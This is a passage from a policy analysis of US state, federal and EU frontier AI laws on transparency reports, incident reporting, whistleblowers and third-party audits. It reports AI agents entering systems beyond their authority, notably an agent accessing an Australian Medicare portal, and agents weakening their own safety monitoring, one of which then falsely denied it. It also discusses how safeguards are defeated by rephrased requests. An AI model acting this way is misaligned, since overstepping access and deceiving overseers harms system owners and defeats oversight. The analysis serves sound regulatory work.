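The laws differ most over who may read the redacted passages. SB 53's disclosure rules give no state office a routine right to them, so the Attorney General would probably have to open an investigation to read them. In Illinois, the outside auditor sees everything the developer redacted, but the state receives only a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the law, keeps the redactions even when the state asks for the report. A private firm paid by the developer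 would then know more than the Attorney General. PolicyRisk reports that the July federal bill would require developers to give the Under Secretary unredacted copies, which is the better approach if the government can protect them.

### One biological test, three versions

A hypothetical example shows how a law might divide the information. A developer asks 120 people with no laboratory training to plan how to produce a virus. Half use the developer's model with its safeguards switched off, and half use only an internet search. Eighteen of the 60 people with the model (30%) produce a workable plan, compared with nine of the 60 without it (15%).

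The developer could truthfully write that the model doubled the success rate. It could also write that the test barely distinguished the effect from chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from almost zero to about 30 percentage points. Under SB 53, it could probably just write that the model stayed below the company's threshold. Readers need the numbers to see that all three statements describe the same result.

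| Part of the result | Public | Vetted researchers | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants, success rates, margin of error | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company's threshold and its decision on release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Previous model's result on the same test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Individual scores and scoring rules | No | Yes, without names | Yes |
| Steps where the model helped most | No | With security clearance | Yes |
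| Conversations, and prompts that defeated safeguards | No | For harmless substitute tasks | Yes, in a secure facility |

The public version contains nothing that would help someone make a virus. Researchers could use the scoring rules to judge whether the "workable" plans would have worked, and could repeat the study with a harmless organism. The regulator needs the conversations because government specialists may recognise a dangerous step that the company's graders missed.

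### How much companies disclose

The most systematic measure of disclosure is an annual index from researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices. Seven did, and the researchers gathered information on the other six themselves, with some help from an AI agent.

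Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year and OpenAI's by 14. Part of the decline may reflect stricter scoring, because the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. But companies also cooperated less, and only 30% of those the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74%. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, stopped disclosing the training compute and energy use that it had revealed the year before.

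The total score is a fairly weak guide to catastrophic risk, since a company can lose points for not disclosing its water use or how it pays data workers. The findings on testing are more relevant. Companies usually published test results but often gave too little detail for anyone to reproduce them, and only some let outsiders test their models before release. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model may have memorized answers from its training data, so its score can overstate its ability. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them.

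Companies that had signed the EU's Code scored slightly higher than those that had not. This is weak evidence that the Code works, because companies that were already more open may have been more likely to sign, and most of the difference came from subjects such as usage policies.

The index appeared in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so it provides a baseline but cannot show the law's effects. There is little evidence on compliance in 2026, partly because of the laws themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that California does not require audits, so it must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In the EU, companies send their full model reports to the AI Office, and outsiders can review them only if the company also publishes them.

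### Whether disclosure changes conduct

The best-known test of disclosure in another industry is the US Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created it in 1986, after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories had to report how many pounds of each listed chemical they released, and the Environmental Protection Agency published the figures for each factory. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1999.

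Pressure from investors seems to have been one cause of the reported cuts. James Hamilton, in *Pollution as News* (1995), found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most then cut their emissions more than others in their industries. But Congress also tightened air pollution law in 1990. Factories mostly estimated their own releases, too, and some of the reported cuts probably did not happen. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported cuts did not always match the measured ones.

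Restaurant hygiene grades have a similar history. Los Angeles County began posting letter grades in restaurant windows in 1998. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. The study became a standard example of successful disclosure. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it with more data and found that the fall in illness could not be attributed to the grades. A very large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades began, so illness would have fallen anyway, and it fell by as much in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

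Transparency reports are less likely to change conduct than pollution disclosures or hygiene grades. Pounds of a chemical and letter grades are easy to compare, whereas each AI company chooses its own tests and describes them in its own words. Hygiene grades also come from government inspectors. A polluter gains nothing from reporting high emissions, but an AI company may gain from reporting that its model is dangerously good at finding software flaws, since many customers want that ability and investors might reward a disclosure meant to embarrass the company.

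Wan and colleagues found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored near the middle of the index, which is consistent with weak public pressure. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an especially low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. If so, publication would mostly discourage very poor reporting, and stronger effects would depend on what regulators do with the information.

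### Empty reports, attackers and competitors

Critics of disclosure laws worry that companies will comply without revealing anything. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee acknowledged in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures. A large developer might satisfy the risk section with three sentences saying that it assessed the model under its framework, the model did not exceed any threshold, and one outside evaluator took part.

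A legislature could address this by requiring developers to report the same few facts about every test, such as who ran it, how many attempts the testers made, whether safeguards were on, and the result with its margin of error. Software could then use Illinois's machine-readable format to compare answers from different companies. Without common requirements, disclosures in that format could still be vague and hard to compare. Common requirements may also encourage companies to concentrate on the tests they must report, so an agency would need the power to change the requirements.

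The objection that disclosure helps attackers applies strongly to some details but only weakly to most. An attacker can immediately use a prompt that defeats a safeguard. A success rate is much less useful, since anyone with access to a model can find out roughly what it can do by trying it. Models in internal use are an exception, because a foreign intelligence service might use a published result to decide which company to steal from. The regulator should probably receive those details first.

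Disclosing training methods and data could help competitors, but the safety laws require little disclosure of either. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, though the comparison is imperfect because IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may value openness more than consumers do. An exception for trade secrets addresses most of the concern about competitors, as long as someone outside the company can check that what it redacted was really secret.

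### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak or to silence them, and it protects companies too. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements in advertising under a fairly lenient test. Courts disagree about how far this test extends, and they examine a law much more strictly if it makes a company express an opinion.

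Two decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California show that reporting requirements can be blocked on constitutional grounds. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court blocked parts of a law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. It held that these reports went beyond ordinary commercial facts and revealed the companies' views on controversial subjects. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful material. The businesses had to give those assessments to the state on request but did not have to publish them, so sending a report only to a regulator doesn't remove the constitutional problem.

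An AI company could argue that a catastrophic risk assessment is likewise an opinion about harm, and partly about harm from words, since the listed dangers include a model that explains how to make a weapon. The state could reply that it is asking about the physical safety of a product. Governments have long required drug companies to report side effects and public companies to describe risks to their business. The two social media laws also pressure companies to restrict lawful speech by their users, whereas a transparency report concerns what the developer's own product can do.

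The state probably has the better argument on most items. Release dates, intended uses, the names of outside evaluators and the number of people who completed a test are plainly factual. A requirement to disclose a company's judgement that a risk is "acceptable" is easier to challenge. Government-set thresholds would help, because the company would then report whether its model had exceeded them instead of judging for itself what is acceptable. A careful legislature would also put the factual items and the company's judgements in separate provisions, so that a court could strike down one and leave the other in force.

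## Defining and timing incident reports

A transparency report describes what a developer knew about a model at release. Developers use incident reports to tell the government what went wrong later, or during internal use before release. A law that requires incident reports must specify which events count, how sure the developer must be before the reporting period starts, how long that period lasts, and who receives the report.

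### The rules compared

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident in four parts. New York's amended RAISE Act, printed in the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies that definition, and so does the Illinois law. The July text of the federal FRONTIER Act keeps the four parts but drops an important condition from two of them.

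| Law or bill | What counts | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Theft of weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Discovery | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
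| Illinois S.B. 315 | Same as California | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | State emergency agency and Attorney General |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, infrastructure or fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches | Awareness that the model was involved | 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | California's four parts, but theft and loss of control count without any injury | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; state attorneys general who opt in |

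The American texts also give a developer 24 hours to alert the police or a similar authority when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The EU Code gives a company two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

The FRONTIER Act drops the requirement of death or bodily injury. Under that requirement, a thief could copy a model's weights in March and leave them unused until December, and California would have no right to a report in the meantime. A report made after someone was hurt would come too late to help prevent the injury.

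### The four categories in the FRONTIER Act

The bill, as printed by the U.S. House of Representatives, counts any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as an incident, along with tampering with the weights or copying them out. This is a better rule than California's, because a developer cannot recall stolen weights. It is also very broad. It makes no exception for minor lapses, so an engineer who opens a weights file without the right permission has caused an incident. Yet it leaves out failed attempts, so a developer would not have to report a spy caught just before reaching the weights.

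The bill also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The government would hear of fifty deaths without a developer's help, but the developer's records may be the only evidence that a model was involved. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk sets a high threshold of harm, so an attack with a model-designed pathogen that killed three people probably would not count. The definition also includes only "foreseeable" risks, so a developer could make the absurd argument that it need not report a disaster nobody had predicted.

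The bill does not define *loss of control*. The term could cover only cases in which a developer tries to stop a model and fails, or it could cover any case in which a model does something consequential that nobody authorised. An agent that breaks into another company's computers and stops when its task is finished meets only the broader definition. Congress could avoid disputes over the meaning by listing events that a company can observe, such as a model entering a computer system without the owner's permission, copying its own weights, obtaining passwords that nobody gave it, or continuing after being told to stop.

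The category for deception covers only a model that deceives its own developer, so deceiving a customer's security team doesn't count. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception is sensible, since researchers would otherwise have to report their own experiments. The exception is also fairly narrow. A model that hid its actions during a test of hacking ability could still be reportable, because that test isn't designed to provoke deception. The biggest problem is the requirement that the deception show a materially higher catastrophic risk, because the developer decides whether its own model has become more dangerous.

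### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching healthcare costs got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI described the material as aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (Novaknown, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had also written files to an internal server, but investigators had not confirmed this in September. OpenAI and the Australian government both said there was no evidence that the agent had reached personal records.

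Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives the fullest timeline, drawn largely from the Guardian and OpenAI. The agent entered the portal on 18 June. OpenAI found out in mid-August, while reviewing older activity because of the Hugging Face hack, and emailed a public government inbox on 10 September. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reports Albanese's criticism of the delay.

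The table below shows how each law would have treated the breach, assuming that OpenAI discovered it on 15 August. It also includes the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, and the AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. That version of the RAISE Act also covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" (Willkie, 2025). The House bill would give developers seven days from discovery to report, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

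| Law or bill | Would the breach have counted? | Deadline if it did | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No, because nobody was hurt | 30 August | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, as amended | No, and not yet in effect | 18 August | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| New York, as first passed | Probably | 18 August | Attorney General and homeland security division |
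| Illinois S.B. 315 | No, and not yet in effect | 18 August | State emergency agency and Attorney General |
| EU Code of Practice | Possibly, as a cybersecurity breach | 20 August | AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Only on a broad reading of "loss of control" | 18 August | Under Secretary of Commerce |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | The Commerce Department would decide | 22 August | Secretary of Commerce |

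SB 53 was the only American law in force, and it did not require a report. The first version of the RAISE Act probably fits the case best. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists, as one example of an incident, a model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York replaced its definition of an incident with California's in an amendment the governor signed on 27 March 2026. Whether EU law required a report is uncertain because the breach happened outside Europe, caused no obvious serious harm, and may have involved a model OpenAI was testing but not yet selling.

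None of these laws would have required OpenAI to tell Australia, since the reports go to officials in California, New York, Illinois, Washington or Brussels. Australian law does not clearly require such notice either. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a law firm's analysis, considers how Australia's criminal and privacy laws may apply when an AI gains unauthorised access to data. But Australia's data breach scheme requires the organisation that holds the personal information to give notice, not the intruder. A frontier AI statute could require a developer to notify the owner of any outside system its model enters, at the same time as it notifies the regulator.

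Specifying where the notice goes would also help. Services Australia, the agency that runs the inbox, read OpenAI's email on 11 September, told the country's cyber intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Emails and texts covered in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also suggest delays within the federal government. If a developer wrote to the wrong address, it could meet a 72-hour deadline and the response could still be delayed by a week.

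### The knowledge that starts the clock

A shorter deadline would not have helped much in the Medicare case. About 58 of the 84 days between the breach and the email passed before OpenAI knew that anything had happened. A 72-hour rule would have moved the email up to about day 61, and OpenAI would have had to detect the breach sooner to move it up further.

The Hugging Face case had the same problem on a smaller scale. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), OpenAI was testing how well a combination of models could hack when the models got into Hugging Face's systems. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites sources who said OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted.

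In California, the reporting period starts when the developer "discovers" an incident, which could mean the first alarm or the end of a long investigation. In Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, it starts when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. New York also uses this trigger, alongside a formal determination. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the reasonable-belief test and the 72-hour deadline as improvements on California's law. The test stops a company from delaying its report until it is certain, but it doesn't make a company check its logs, so one that never does would have fewer incidents to report than a careful rival.

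US health privacy rules treat a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation would have known of it by exercising reasonable diligence. They also treat the organisation as knowing whatever any of its staff know, apart from the person responsible for the breach. An AI law could adopt both rules and require developers to monitor what their agents do on outside systems. An agency should probably set minimum requirements for logs and how often someone reviews them, because otherwise a judge would have to decide what diligence means for a company running millions of agents.

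In the Medicare case, OpenAI found the breach only because another incident had prompted it to search its records. A statute could therefore require every developer that reports an incident to search for similar ones within, say, 30 days.

Early reports will often be wrong, and companies reasonably worry about alarming people with incomplete information. OpenAI said it had wanted to give Australian agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The American texts let a developer amend its first report but don't require a second one. Under the EU Code, developers submit a short initial report, updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. This works better because the government gets a quick warning and still receives a full explanation.

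### Contents, recipients and confidentiality

On California's reporting form, developers give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use. New York's form is the same, and the FRONTIER Act's list is similar. None of the three expressly requires developers to report which model was involved, whom the incident affected, what caused it or what they have done about it. The EU Code's list includes all four. The Under Secretary could add them to the federal form by regulation, but California's statute gives the state office no clear power to do so.

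Which agency receives incident reports affects how well a government can respond. California's Office of Emergency Services is used to coordinating urgent responses but has little reason to employ people who understand AI models. New York's Department of Financial Services has received cyber incident reports from banks and insurers under a 72-hour rule since 2017. The Commerce Department houses CAISI, the federal body for AI testing, so it has the most relevant technical staff.

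The federal text may have a gap in the most urgent cases. Developers must report to the Under Secretary within 72 hours "except as provided in" the paragraph on imminent danger, which requires a report only to a law enforcement agency. A developer could read this to mean that a call to the local police replaces the report to Commerce. Congress presumably wants both reports, and could replace "except as provided in" with "in addition to".

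All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to limit access to staff who need the information, but its reporting section does not expressly exempt the reports from federal public records law. To withhold them, the government would have to rely on general exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information. Secrecy encourages developers to be frank, and publishing some reports would reveal unrepaired weaknesses to attackers.

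It can also stop a warning from reaching the people who need it. California lets officials pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, and the Illinois General Assembly adopted almost the same list. Neither list includes foreign governments or private victims. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", a phrase arguably broad enough to include Australia.

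The public will get anonymised annual summaries. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, New York's and the federal one would follow in 2028, and Illinois's in 2029. Because there are so few frontier developers, describing an incident in any detail may identify the company, so summaries that preserve anonymity may reveal very little.

### OpenAI's published incidents

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Under the state laws, a case that hurt nobody is reportable only if the model deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nothing reported about the Medicare or Hugging Face breaches clearly meets that test, so probably few, if any, of the 19 cases are reportable.

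Under the FRONTIER Act, how many of the cases must be reported depends almost entirely on what "loss of control" means. The broad reading could cover most of them, but the narrow reading might cover none, since an agent can exceed its instructions without resisting being stopped. This ambiguity gives a company little guidance and a strong reason to choose the narrow reading.

Two further cases, which OpenAI described on 20 October, show how hard the deception category is to apply. Agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. The false denial looks like deception of the developer, but it is much less clear that it "demonstrates" a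 higher catastrophic risk when the developer cannot explain it. A better rule would make any unauthorised weakening of safety monitoring reportable and leave the explanation for the final report.

### Near misses

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of a safeguard or luck. Near misses are worth reporting mainly because serious harm may be too rare to reveal a problem early. Suppose that one in every 200 unauthorised break-ins by AI agents causes serious harm. After 100 break-ins, there is a 61% chance (0.995^100) that none has caused serious harm, in which case a regulator that receives only reports of such harm would have heard nothing. With reports of all 100, it could see which models were involved and which safeguards had failed.

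The current laws cover few near misses. Theft of model weights is reportable under the FRONTIER Act even if no one is injured, and deception can be reportable under all the current laws even if it causes no harm. The EU Code covers data on near misses only when they appear connected to a serious incident. New York's original definition was the broadest, since evidence of increased risk was enough to make an incident reportable.

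The main objection to requiring reports of near misses is volume. If a developer's agents carried out 10 million tasks a day, and one task in 100,000 included a blocked attempt to exceed the agent's permissions, the developer would have 100 near misses a day, or 36,500 a year. If an official spent two hours on each, reviewing this one company's reports would take about 40 full-time staff. American banking shows what can happen when firms report anything that might matter. Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In a 2018 survey of large banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, the typical bank heard back from law enforcement on about 4% of its reports. That figure may understate the reports' value, because investigators can search old reports without contacting the bank, but it suggests that officials act on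 few of them individually.

A broad reporting duty could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. If every blocked attempt creates paperwork, a developer may log fewer attempts or make its alarms less sensitive.

Tiered reporting would address much of this. Developers would still have 24 hours to report incidents that put lives at imminent risk. They would have 72 hours to report theft of weights, entry into outside systems and interference with monitoring, even if no harm resulted. They would report other near misses every three months as counts in fixed categories, with a full description of the few most serious. Large developers must already send the states a quarterly summary of risks from internal use, so the counts could go in the same document. The Medicare breach would need an individual report, while an agent's attempt to enter a restricted system would only be counted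 if it was blocked and gave up.

Moran's bill applies a similar idea inside government by requiring the Commerce Department to report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders within 48 hours. The weakness of any tiered system is that the company decides which tier each event belongs in. An agency would need the power to inspect a sample of the events classed as minor and move any that are misclassified to a higher tier. It would also have to be careful about punishing companies for what they volunteer, which is why aviation authorities run confidential reporting schemes.

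### The delay over cyber incident reports

In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). It requires organisations in sectors such as energy, water and finance to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. But Congress left it to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to define which organisations and incidents the law covers, and the duty to report begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect.

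CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organisations. Industry groups objected that it covered too many organisations and too many kinds of incident. CISA then missed its October 2025 deadline for a final rule and moved the target to May 2026. In June 2026, Khan observed that a reportable incident still had no settled definition four years after the law passed. She was warning about OpenAI's proposal for federal law, which used the phrase "critical safety incident" without defining it precisely.

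Part of the delay came from the number and variety of organisations, which would be a much smaller problem for a law covering a few AI developers. Such a law could more easily repeat the decision to delay the reporting duty until the definition is settled. Moran's bill comes close to this, because the Commerce Department would decide which models it covers and set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers. The FRONTIER Act puts its definition in the statute and gives the Under Secretary 180 days to open a reporting channel, so reports could begin within months. Companies and courts would still be left to dispute what "loss of control" means.

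A legislature can let an agency refine the definition of a reportable incident without letting it delay the duty to report. In 1984 Congress passed default bans on dumping hazardous waste that would take effect if the Environmental Protection Agency missed its deadlines for detailed rules. An AI statute could likewise include a plain list of reportable events that applies from a fixed date unless the agency has replaced it.

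### What reports miss, and whistleblowers

A reporting duty works only if someone at the company notices the event, recognises that it qualifies and is willing to report it. Employees who can safely report concerns outside the company help when managers misclassify or hide an event, but not when nobody at the company has noticed it. They can also warn about weak security before an incident happens. OpenAI staff reportedly did so internally, without success, months before the Hugging Face hack.

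California's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (CalMatters, 2025). A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the employee who made the disclosure monthly updates, and show the disclosures to officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

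These rules may not cover contractors, or engineers who build agents but have no responsibility for risk. The list of people to whom a covered employee may safely speak also omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports. California's general whistleblower law partly compensates, since it protects employees who report suspected violations of the law to any government agency. But an employee who wanted to report the Medicare breach would have had difficulty getting protection under either law. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach, a statistics portal poses no obvious catastrophic risk, and a breach of Australian law is not a violation of US state or federal law.

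Illinois copied most of California's text and added its emergency agency to the list of recipients, but it left out the rules that help an employee win in court. Its statute creates no right to sue and does not list retaliation among the violations that carry a civil penalty, so employees must rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. It also exempts employee reports made under "Section 30" from public records requests, although the whistleblower provisions are in section 20. Unlike California's law, the amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). New York employees have only the state's general labour law, which protects people who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

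The EU's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the Act. The directive also protects contractors, former staff and job applicants, and in some circumstances people who go to the press.

The summary of the July FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists nine sections, none of them on whistleblowers. The bill would let any member of the public, including employees, report an incident confidentially, but nothing in its reporting section would stop a company from dismissing an employee it identified as the source. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report security weaknesses or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if no law had been broken. It would also bar companies from making them sign those rights away. That last provision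 responds to a practice at OpenAI, which until May 2024 asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing their vested shares.

If Congress adopts the FRONTIER Act's reporting duties, it could add Grassley's protections to the same statute and extend them to disclosures made to the Under Secretary. An employee who disagreed with the company's reading of "loss of control" could then report the facts to the official who must decide what the phrase means.

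## Checking compliance from outside the company

Incident reports and whistleblowing depend on people inside a company to notice a problem and speak up. Outside checks reduce that dependence and have gained broad support. OpenAI asked Congress in September 2026 to require independent assessment, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). A month later, News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that California and dozens of countries were among those wanting mandatory audits, and that lawmakers were still learning what evaluators do.

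### Audits, assessments and tests

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes several related kinds of third-party assessment, three of which matter most for a statute. In a *compliance audit*, an outsider checks whether a developer did what it committed to in its safety framework. In an *adequacy assessment*, the outsider judges whether the framework would keep risk acceptably low even if the developer followed it perfectly. In *direct testing*, testers try to make the model itself do something dangerous.

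Suppose a framework allows release if the model's safeguards block at least 95% of a fixed set of 1,000 requests for help with biological weapons. The company runs the test, the safeguards block 962 requests, and a committee reviews the result and approves the release. An auditor who reads the logs and interviews the committee will find that the company fully complied.

An assessor would object to the threshold because an attacker can keep rephrasing a request. About 3.8% of the requests got through, so if each attempt is independent, 50 attempts give an 86% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.962^50). The company has therefore failed the assessment despite passing the audit. Both reviews could also miss a flaw that appears nowhere in the company's records, such as a phrasing that defeats the model's safeguards nearly every time. Testers might find it by attacking the model for a week.

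According to DLA Piper, the June draft of the Great American AI Act gave the compliance check and the adequacy assessment to the same licensed organisation. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, printed by the U.S. House of Representatives, separates them. Every large developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance. Only very large developers, of which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates there are about five, must also retain a licensed verifier to assess adequacy. A developer in the middle tier could therefore keep the 95% threshold and pass its audit every year without an adequacy assessment.

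The compliance auditor does not need a licence but must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. Its report describes any material departures from the framework and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework.

### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

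An organisation that wants to become a verifier first submits a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan sets out the benchmarks and methods the organisation will use, how it will prescribe fixes and check that the developer makes them, and how it will keep its methods up to date. It also lists any subcontractors and the qualifications of the staff doing the work. Because each verifier proposes its own tests, the tests may differ considerably between verifiers.

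Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find, among other things, that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. The Under Secretary must also find that every element of the applicant's plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models the applicant assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation, which the bill defines as benefits outweighing catastrophic risk. Nobody could meet this second requirement as literally written, because a verifier can't ensure that a developer takes its advice. "Adequate to determine whether" would be better.

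The independence finding is hard to reconcile with a market of about five customers. Section 4 of the bill forbids a compliance auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids fees that depend on the result. Section 5, on licensed verifiers, contains neither rule and leaves conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations. The verifiers have the more sensitive job, so Congress should apply at least the same prohibitions to them.

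A developer that has retained a verifier must give the verifier timely access to the unredacted materials, records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The developer may impose security rules only if they are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The verifier must describe any material limit on its access in its report. Compliance auditors have weaker access rights, since a developer can make them work on its premises and restrict their note-taking.

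The verifier decides how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't withhold unfavorable findings. However, the text doesn't prohibit the verifier from showing the developer a draft first. The lead assessor must sign a certificate that the report is accurate and omits nothing material.

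Corrective action would follow a fixed timetable. If the developer received a report on 1 March, it would have until 15 March to tell the verifier what it had done or intended to do about the recommendations. The verifier would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps were adequate. By 31 March the developer would have to send the Under Secretary a summary that included the opinion. If new information undermined the verifier's conclusions, the verifier would have seven days to file a supplemental report.

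The bill does not itself require a developer to carry out the recommendations. A company could meet the section's deadlines by replying on time that it intended to do nothing. The Under Secretary must write rules on the "circumstances mandating corrective action", so those rules may later create such a duty. The bill could instead require the developer to adopt each recommendation or an equally effective measure, unless the Under Secretary excuses the developer.

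The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence on finding that the verifier submitted a misleading plan, seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or uses obsolete methods. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if a model the verifier approved fails to achieve acceptable risk mitigation, unless the verifier shows that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer's failure to make the fix was to blame.

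This gives a verifier a good reason to write down its worries, but what counts as failure is less clear. A disaster does not prove that a model's expected benefits were smaller than its risks, and a model can be far too dangerous for years without causing one. A verifier threatened with revocation would therefore have many grounds to dispute that it had failed.

Revocation is also nearly the only sanction that verifiers face. The bill allows lawsuits against them over catastrophic harm only for death or serious injury, and the plaintiff must prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. It forbids them to knowingly misrepresent facts but sets no fine for it, although the general federal law against false statements to the government would probably apply. Without some protection from lawsuits, few organisations could afford insurance for this work. The immunity could still be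 narrower, for example by excluding gross negligence.

If Congress passed the bill on 1 February 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 31 July. The bill sets no deadline for granting the first licence, but if that happened six months after the rules were due, the largest developers would have until early 2029 to retain a verifier, and the first reports might not arrive until that summer.

### Government evaluators and other plans

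| Law or proposal | Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Third-party auditors; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Compliance; adequacy |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Models that need federal approval for release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Models, before internal use or release |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | Auditors whom developers hire | Large developers' compliance |
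| Cantwell plan | Government and third-party testers; independent auditors | Models, continuously, and compliance with federal standards |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Developers and their models, periodically |

The Illinois duty closely resembles the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit and has the limitation shown in the example above. It is the only one of these plans that a legislature has enacted.

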